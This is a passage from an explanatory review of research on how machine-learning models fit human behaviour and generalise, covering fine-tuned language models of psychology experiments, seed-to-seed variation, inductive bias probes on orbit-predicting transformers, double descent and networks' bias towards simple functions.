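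Fine-tuning sometimes worsened a model's predictions on one task while improving its average fit to ten million choices. In the Stroop task, people see colour words in ink of a different colour and have to ignore either the word or the ink colour. Fine-tuning raised the misfit on this task from 0.28 to 0.63 nats for the Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, and from 0.29 to 0.45 nats for the Llama model with 3 billion. The smallest and largest models in both families improved on the task, so the harm didn't simply rise or fall with size.

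Oh and Gobet's results support a fairly narrow conclusion about data, because every fraction of Psych-101 they used contained all 160 experiments. The shrinking gains therefore came from adding more people to the same experiments. Adding more kinds of experiment might help much more, especially on unseen tasks, but they didn't test this. The narrow band of results on Psych-101 also doesn't prove that the models had reached the noise ceiling, the best prediction the data allow. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 64 lowered the smallest Qwen model's misfit from 0.528 to 0.513, nearly as much as enlarging it to 14 billion weights had. All the models used adapters and learned by imitating the next choice, and Oh and Gobet grant that this method may have failed to extract some of the structure in the data.

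Another of their comparisons shows how much the kind of data matters. Socrates is a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 people in social-science experiments. Its data came from several times as many participants as Centaur's, but its 14-billion-weight version averaged 8.65 nats on Psych-101, where lower is better and guessing scores about 1. That score corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 5,700 for the actual response, so part of the problem may be a mismatch in answer format. But Socrates was also trained to predict how a population with given characteristics would answer a question, whereas the task in Psych-101 is to predict what one person will do next, given everything that person has done so far.

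### Flexible methods and economic theories

The performance of much simpler models also depends on which situations the training data cover. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) gathered data from 44 groups of participants across 14 papers. Each person had valued two-outcome lotteries in the same way as Fudenberg and colleagues' students. Andrews and colleagues compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two flexible machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the lotteries by yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a lottery from the answers for similar lotteries.

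Within a single group, the flexible methods had a small advantage. They had lower held-out error than either theory in 38 of the 44 groups, though prospect theory's error was on average only 6 per cent above the random forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 means the transferred method did as well as the best directly fitted one. Across all pairs of groups, the middle 90 per cent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest was as accurate as prospect theory when transfer went well, but far less accurate when it went badly.

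The forest had trouble with new lotteries, but it predicted the behaviour of new people as well as prospect theory did. One of the papers had data from 30 countries, and 29 of the samples used the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test with these samples alone, the ranges of transfer error were almost identical for all the methods. This counts against the explanation that the forest was so flexible that it learned the quirks of one group of people.

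A small example of theirs shows why. Suppose the only training record is one person's $3 valuation of a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal chances. Expected utility theory can fit this exactly by assuming a certain degree of caution, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If another person values the same lottery at $4, both predictions are $1 too low. Now suppose someone values a different lottery, which pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, at $11. With the same degree of caution, the theory predicts a little under $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery always pays at least $10.

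The full data show the same pattern. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the probabilities varied. When one of those groups supplied the training data, the forest's error on a new group was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when the training data came from any other group. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between the methods. So the theories' advantage is greatest where the data cover few kinds of situation, and wider data can partly substitute for a good theory. Andrews and colleagues tested no neural networks, and their training sets were all far less varied than Psych-101, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about Centaur.

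### Training language models as assistants

Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions, reason through problems or handle images. This later stage, called post-training, usually aims at good answers rather than typical human ones. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on how well models predict human behaviour.

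They assembled Psych-201 for this, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. It covers more kinds of experiment and more countries than Psych-101, and includes more children and older people. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions, and expressed the difference in misfit as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small.

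Post-training made almost every model worse at predicting people's behaviour. The average drop was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also handle images. Among Qwen's instruction-following models, the drop grew from one generation to the next.

| Generation | Loss from post-training (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
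| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models got better at predicting human choices over the same generations. Better text prediction was therefore still improving these predictions, while changes in post-training removed a growing share of the gain.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top predictions matched the most common human response less often than base models' did. Post-training might also make models overconfident, which would worsen the fit even when the top prediction is right, but overconfidence alone would not change which response a model ranks first. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. One plausible reason is that people reason with shortcuts and make predictable mistakes that developers train reasoning models to avoid.

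Telling a model about the participant, a popular way to try to improve fit, had almost no effect. Binz and colleagues put each person's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire results at the start of the document when these were available. The change in fit ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02. The models may have been unable to use these details, or the details may carry little information about a person's choices.

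Further training can also help. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's fit by 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on tasks in Psych-201 that were new to it, about twice the average loss from training a model to reason. Whether further training makes a language model more or less like people depends on whether it rewards human responses or correct ones.

### Reading times

Even training only on human text can reduce a model's fit to another kind of human behaviour, the time people take to read each word. People read unexpected words more slowly, and psychologists have long used language models to measure how unexpected a word is. This measure, called surprisal, is the model's negative log-likelihood on that word.

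Early studies found that models with lower average surprisal predicted reading times better. Later studies with larger models found the opposite, as in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022). In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) followed the eight Pythia models through training to find where the relationship reverses. These models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order, and their developers released copies from many points during training.

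The reading data came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and ten people whose eyes were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted reading times from simple properties of each word, such as its length and position in the sentence. They then added each model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved.

For most of the models, surprisal predicted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, which is less than one per cent of their training. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting text, but their surprisal predicted reading times less well. Model size made no consistent difference at the peak, but by the end of training, every increase in size made the fit worse.

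Oh and Schuler suggest that the models had become better than people at predicting the next word. After training on 300 billion tokens, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime, a model may predict a rare noun that surprises a human reader. Its surprisal for that word is then low, so the predicted reading time is too short. Their earlier work had found the largest errors of this kind on words such as nouns and adjectives. The explanation also fits other researchers' finding that limiting a model's access to earlier words made its surprisal match reading times better.

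When Oh and Schuler trained still smaller models, the fit to reading times improved with size up to a point and then declined. The best fit came from a model of moderate size with a moderate amount of training. Binz and colleagues note that base models also predict reading times better than versions post-trained to follow instructions.

These results test only one way of using a language model, in which the logarithm of reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so they don't show that a large model lacks the information needed to predict how people read. In a somewhat similar test, Binz and colleagues examined how well a model's uncertainty about a choice predicts how long people take to make it. Across nearly four million response times, the regression with Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, against 75 per cent with Llama's. Centaur had never trained on response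 times, but it had trained on choices made by people in the same experiments.

### Vision models and the brain

Vision researchers can compare a model with brain activity as well as with behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to name the objects in photographs. They varied the number of weights and the number of training photographs, from one per category to the full datasets of more than a million. None of the networks was trained on data from people or monkeys.

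The researchers compared behaviour by measuring whether a network confused the same objects in 240 images as primates did. They compared brain activity using recordings from four areas along the pathway the primate brain uses to recognise objects. They fitted a linear regression from a network's internal activity to the recordings on 90 per cent of the images and tested it on the rest. They then scaled the scores so that 1 was the best possible.

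Larger networks and more photographs improved both scores at first. The fitted curves then separate:

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4C^(−0.06)

brain activity: S = 0.48 − 0.55C^(−0.16)

With unlimited training computation, the models' score for matching human behaviour would approach 1, and their score for matching brain activity would stop at 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling current methods may be enough to match how people recognise objects, but won't produce better models of the brain areas involved.

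The forecast limit for behaviour is 1, but progress towards it would be slow. With an exponent of 0.06, ten times as much computation reduces the remaining shortfall by only 13 per cent, and halving it takes roughly 100,000 times as much. The limit is also an extrapolation far beyond the trained networks, and extrapolations of this kind proved very uncertain for text.

Adding training images helped more than adding weights. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, as computation C increases, it is best to raise the number of images in proportion to C^0.7 and the number of weights in proportion to C^0.3. Networks trained on photographs of places scored below the trend for general photographs, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the match. Designs with a stronger inductive bias, such as networks that apply the same small filter across the whole image, matched the brain better when data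 were scarce, but the different designs reached similar scores with enough data.

The two curves show that a network's mistakes can keep becoming more like those of primates without its internal activity getting any closer to theirs, at least as far as a linear regression can detect. Training on behaviour itself may bring internal activity somewhat closer. Binz and colleagues used existing brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task and found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. For five people reading short sentences, a task unlike anything in Psych-101, the gain was barely detectable, with the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rising by 0.007.

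## Why models that fit equally well can differ on new cases

A short counting argument shows how many functions fit a set of records and how widely those functions disagree on other cases. Finding out whether trained networks end up with different functions requires experiments.

### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose a function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n possible inputs, and researchers have observed the right output for m of the inputs. A function fits if it gives the right output for all m. A function that fits can give any of the k outputs for each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit.

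Fixing the answer for one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 unseen inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give that answer. This number is the same for every answer, so the fitting functions divide equally among the k possible answers. For example, with two buttons, five situations and three observations, four functions fit. For the fourth situation, two of them give left and two give right.

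Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this one with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The observations are that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these observations, and for each possible output at 0, about 15 quintillion (19^15) of them give that output.

Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0. But the following formula also fits, if the arithmetic wraps round at 19 like a clock with 19 hours:

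f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ matches all three observations. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 on the 19-hour clock, so f₂ gives 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so the two formulas disagree at all sixteen unseen inputs.

Preferring straight lines to f₂ may be sensible, but the three observations provide no reason for it. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the size of f₂'s family is not a reason to reject it either, because f₂ belongs to more than one family. It is one of 130,321 formulas on this clock with powers up to x³, a family so large that it can fit three points too easily. But it is also one of only 361 formulas of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and there are just as many straight lines. If f₂ is the true function, a learner that considers only this smaller family will do well, and one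 that considers only straight lines will do badly.

Success on earlier problems cannot provide one by itself either. The same count applies if each input is a whole problem and each output is its complete solution, so among the functions that fit the problems solved so far, every solution to the next problem is equally common. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one fixed function all its life. Each day, only the creatures that answer that day's input correctly survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor has answered all three correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen gets the fourth day's input right, which is no better than chance.

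### What a held-out test removes

A held-out test adds observations, so it rules out some of the functions that fit the training data. If f₁ is the true function and researchers also test the inputs 2 and 15, f₂ fails and only one in 361 of the fitting functions passes. That still leaves about 800 quadrillion, which again divide equally among the nineteen answers at 0. One of them is

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)(x − 2)(x − 15)

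which gives 4 at 0. Trying functions at random until one passes the held-out test therefore brings a researcher no closer to the right answer at 0.

Real held-out cases are a random sample from the source of the training data, which makes the test more informative about that source. A function that is wrong on one per cent of the source's cases has only a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of getting 300 random cases right. If a researcher chose the function before the test and it gets all 300 right, that is good evidence that its error rate on that source is below one per cent. But if the source never supplies the input 0, the function's answer to that input can't affect the result, however long the test is. The test also tends to miss errors on rare inputs. A function that is wrong on one case in 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance of getting all 300 right.

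D'Amour and colleagues show that a model with only two adjustable numbers can have the same problem. Their example is a standard epidemic model, whose numbers are the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The three pairs of values below are illustrative. The peak share of people infectious at once follows from the model's equations as 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is β × D.

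| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate (per day) | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

Holding back some of the early days as a test would not distinguish between these forecasts, because all three pairs predict those days equally well. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

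In the counting argument, every function counts equally, but training is more likely to produce some functions than others. If this bias is strong enough, every run could end up with the same function. Researchers can test this by training a network several times and changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

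### One training procedure, many networks

An early large test of this kind used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of it and the order of the training examples.

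They then tested whether the 100 networks used the shortcut of treating a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. A network that uses this shortcut will wrongly predict that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor."

| Test sentences | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same source as training | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
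| Same words, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The networks varied widely on some kinds of new sentence and agreed on others. All 100 got nearly every passive sentence wrong. Agreement between several training runs on a new case therefore shows that the procedure reliably leads to that answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

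McCoy and colleagues think the misfit has many low points that are equally good on the training data, and that the initial weights and the order of examples determine which one a training run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. In that work, networks that used sentence structure and networks that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of low misfit with higher misfit between them.

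D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in networks for several other tasks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, more than twenty times as large, and 0.3 points on brightened versions. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its score on the altered ones.

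Larger models and more data didn't remove the variation. Thirty classifiers that started from a network pretrained on a far larger collection of images averaged 86.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On photographs with altered contrast, their standard deviation was 1.9 points.

In another test, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to predict how similar people would rate two sentences. The 100 resulting networks predicted held-out ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each network rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some networks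 but only 0.3 in others, so fitting the human ratings did little to determine how the networks used gender.

Some differences between runs arise by chance from the choice of test cases. To estimate the size of this effect, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over unlimited data from the same source. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the runs. McCoy and colleagues' range of 66 points is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test cases.

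Sometimes the seed also changes the held-out score substantially. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on common language tests and found a standard deviation in accuracy of about 4 points on the most variable task. These differences are easier to handle than underspecification because they show up in the held-out score.

### Language models from different seeds

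McCoy and colleagues kept the pretrained model fixed and suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) have since repeated it for the Pythia language models in *PolyPythias*, bringing the total to ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training went much the same way for most seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. This counts against the idea that a seed can change everything about a model.

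*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models from five of the ten seeds by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next token in ordinary text. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, as they began to use the preceding words, they moved apart. Their misfit fell throughout, so in this second phase they were getting better at predicting text while becoming less alike.

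After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models finished further apart than they were before training. So even in-distribution, models with a similar average misfit could still make different predictions on uncommon cases. The trend with size suggests that much larger models might agree more, though the largest tested had only 410 million weights.

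In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. One possible rule is that a valid string has as many opening as closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the two rules fitted the training data equally well. All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings.

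Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but doesn't nest correctly. The networks fell into distinct groups. Some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. That small group must have used a different method on ordinary strings, because checking only the first symbol gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed. The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow from its internal activity on ordinary strings, which the accuracy score doesn't measure.

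In the most recent seed study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) also looked for the cause inside the networks. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by a code, without giving its coordinates. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups.

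The 278 networks' final pretraining misfits were all within 5 per cent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only 15 reached 30 per cent, and neither of the usual scores, pretraining misfit and accuracy on held-out fine-tuning examples, distinguished them from the rest. The 10 per cent of networks with the lowest pretraining misfit included two of the 15, about as many as a random 10 per cent would. The median network was 89 per cent accurate on held-out examples like those used in fine-tuning, and networks that failed the mixed test did as well on these examples as those that passed.

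Yang and Park then trained two of the poor networks to imitate a good network's outputs on ordinary pretraining text. The poor networks' most likely next token matched the good network's 81 per cent of the time before this training and 83 to 84 per cent afterwards. Their accuracy on the mixed test stayed at about 7 per cent, so fitting the good network's behaviour more closely did not improve generalisation here. Training them instead to copy the good network's internal activity at one layer raised their accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent. The improvement in imitation was small, though, and the training text contained no examples of the new task, so imitating outputs might work better with other data.

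Yang and Park found smaller differences between the Pythia seeds. They fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked them questions that required combining two of the facts. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent across seeds for models with 160 million weights, and from 30 to 54 per cent for those with 410 million. Pretraining a model many times is expensive, so there is little comparable evidence for the largest language models.

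### Testing what a network extrapolates from

Seed experiments show that networks differ, but not what each has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network learns from planetary orbits, because physicists know the law behind them. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like either account, or neither.

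Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it the planets' positions at regular intervals. On held-out systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

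An inductive bias probe tests what the network had learned by measuring how it extends a small amount of new data. The probe has six steps when applied to the planets.

1. Choose the state that the proposed theory says should matter. In Newtonian mechanics, this is the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different invented function of the state.
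3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Collect all 100 copies' predictions for the same set of new inputs.
5. Compare pairs of inputs. If the network extrapolates from the state, two inputs with similar states should get similar predictions from each copy, and inputs with very different states generally should not.
6. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and learns from the same datasets.

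The probe checks whether the network learns a function that the theory allows. It doesn't score accuracy, because many functions of the state can fit 100 examples.

They also use a simpler task that makes the idea easier to see. A walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. Each small dataset assigns 0 or 1 to each position at random, so every copy of a network that keeps track of position should give these two sequences the same answer. One score measures how consistently inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and another measures how well the predictions separate inputs with different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

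A transformer trained on these walks always predicted a legal next step, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states. A transformer trained on the board game Othello predicted a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time and scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. It was worse at separating different boards that allowed the same next moves. A network doesn't need to tell such boards apart to predict a legal move.

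The orbit network also did badly on the probe. Its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

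A possible objection to the force test is that the network can't work out the force from the positions alone, because a planet's orbit round a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, while the force on it does. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only distance changed within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements reveal the masses. That network also did badly on the probe, and the search again found a wrong law.

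The networks may still have learned something useful. With more fine-tuning data, the Othello transformer identified which colour had more pieces on the board with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the same kind of network without pretraining. The probe tests how a network generalises from few examples, and a network that does badly on it can still be a good starting point for further training.

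Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025. They gave the models ten force values from an orbit with 450 observations and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the test was small, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and newer models have replaced all three.

### Design choices that lead to Newton's law

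In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure to three design choices.

One factor was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points in its internal map, a poor basis for calculating distance. The map improved with fewer bins, and the network didn't need to learn one when it was given the coordinates themselves.

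Using the coordinates also made small errors grow when the network predicted many steps ahead from its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the version with bins, but it still had not learned Newton's account.

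What made the difference was the number of past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A planet's acceleration points towards the sun and is proportional to 1/r². A network that receives only the planet's last two positions can predict the next one by working out this acceleration. A network that receives 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

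Liu and colleagues tested for both methods using linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers gives a particular quantity. The table shows the fraction of each quantity's variation that the best probe recovered.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's method over Newton's.

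The exchange shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to compute Newtonian forces from orbits, so the earlier failure wasn't an unavoidable limit of such networks. It also shows that a design choice can determine which account of the orbits a network learns, and that the choice that gives better predictions can lead to the less general account.

Liu and colleagues expect a network like their short-context one to generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they didn't run the inductive bias probe on it, so we don't know whether it would extend Newton's law to new problems. A linear probe can't settle this, because it can find a quantity inside a network that the network wouldn't use on a new task. Liu and colleagues' simulations were also simpler, because the sun always had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the sun's mass varied, and a network can't work it out from two positions,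 so it would need a longer history.

Liu and colleagues also knew in advance that two past positions are enough for Newton's law, which is why they tried two. Someone who trains a network on human choices has no such law for deciding how much of a person's history to give the network.

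## Why overparameterised networks generalise, and whether that answers the worry

Most of the functions that fit a dataset do no better than chance on cases outside it, yet trained networks usually predict held-out data well. Training therefore favours some of these functions over others. If researchers knew which functions it favours and why, they would have some evidence, besides the fit, about how a network will behave in situations nobody has recorded.

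### Why statisticians expected overfitting

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) repeats a joke that Enrico Fermi credited to John von Neumann: with four parameters he could fit an elephant, and with five make it wiggle its trunk. On the traditional view, a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits noise, so the best size lies in between.

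A short calculation gives this view some support. Suppose a learner picks from a list of H functions and finds one that gets all m training cases right. A function with error rate ε gets m random cases right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any function on the list with an error rate above ε passes by luck is then at most H × e^(−εm). If we set this chance to δ and solve for ε, we find that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen function's error rate is no more than

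ε = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 64 training cases, a list of 361 functions and δ = 0.05, the limit on the error rate is 14 per cent. If the list contains all 2^128 ways of answering 128 yes-or-no questions, the limit is 143 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

The formula can't guarantee that a flexible learner will do well, but the learner still might. The formula also treats every function on the list alike, whereas the main explanations of why networks generalise all depend in some way on differences between functions.

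### Double descent

Held-out error often falls as a model grows, rises as the model approaches a perfect fit to its training data, and falls again as the model grows further. Wilson notes that this pattern, called double descent, also appears in simple linear models, so we can work out a small example exactly.

Suppose that 40 independent, normally distributed features of a situation determine how highly people rate it. Five of them each account for a tenth of the variation in ratings, and the other 35 share the remaining half equally. A researcher has 20 ratings and fits a weighted sum of the p strongest features to them. When many sets of weights fit perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. In the table, an error of 1 is what the researcher would get by always predicting the average rating.

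| Features used | Average training error | Average held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 1.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 5.97 |
| 22 | 0 | 5.47 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.50 |

Here s is the share of the variation that comes from the omitted features, and n is the number of ratings. The average held-out error is s(n − 1)/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1, and (1 − s)(1 − n/p) + s(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) when p is greater than n + 1. It is infinite when p is from n − 1 to n + 1.

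With 20 features and 20 ratings, exactly one set of weights fits the ratings exactly. Those weights also have to account for the effects of the omitted features, which usually requires large positive and negative weights that cancel out on the recorded ratings but not on new ones. With 40 features, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent finds one without such extremes. The largest model therefore beats the best small one, although it has twice as many weights as data points. This result depends on which perfect fit training finds, because other sets of 40 weights fit the same 20 ratings just as well but have arbitrarily large held-out error.

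More data can also make predictions worse for a while. If the researcher always uses 30 features, the formulas give an error of 0.75 with 20 ratings, 4.20 with 28 and 0.29 with 60. The error rises at 28 ratings because the number of ratings is then close to the number of weights.

*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second descent to well-chosen inductive biases. It also cites later work that found curves with any number of peaks, depending on how the data and the learner's biases interact. The number of weights alone therefore does not reliably predict how well a network will generalise.

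### Benign overfitting

A model can also fit the chance details in its training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and Wilson shows that simple linear models can do it too.

For example, suppose that 100 people rate the same film and their ratings vary by chance around an average. A model predicts each rating as a shared number a plus an adjustment for that person. The input for each person's adjustment is c for that person and 0 for everyone else. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, fits all 100 ratings exactly and ends with

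a = (sum of the ratings) / (100 + c²)

For a new person, the model predicts a, because training never changed the weight on that person's adjustment. If c is 0.1, a is 99.99 per cent of the average rating, which is almost the best possible prediction. The model has memorised the noise, but in weights that don't affect its predictions for new people. If c is 10, a is only half the average, so the model predicts new ratings badly. The model fits the training data perfectly in both cases, and whether the overfitting is benign depends on how the researcher scaled an input.

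Overfitting in real networks is often only partly benign. Zhang and colleagues' networks, for instance, did worse on new photographs the more random labels they had memorised.

### A built-in preference for simple functions

These examples use linear models, where we can work out exactly which fit gradient descent finds. For deep networks, Mingard and colleagues argue that the crucial bias is towards simple functions. They tested this on functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers. They trained networks on 64 of the combinations until the networks got all 64 answers right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and picking one of them at random did no better than chance on the test half.

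They measured a function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shortens its list of answers. The more the list shortens, the simpler the function, so one whose answers alternate between yes and no counts as simple. They then gave an untrained network random weights 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits.

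The strength of this bias matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each function has probability 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to be simple as complex. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 40 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 20, even though each one is about a thousand times less likely.

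Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse on simple targets and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. Neither can beat random choice when averaged over all possible targets, as the counting theorem requires.

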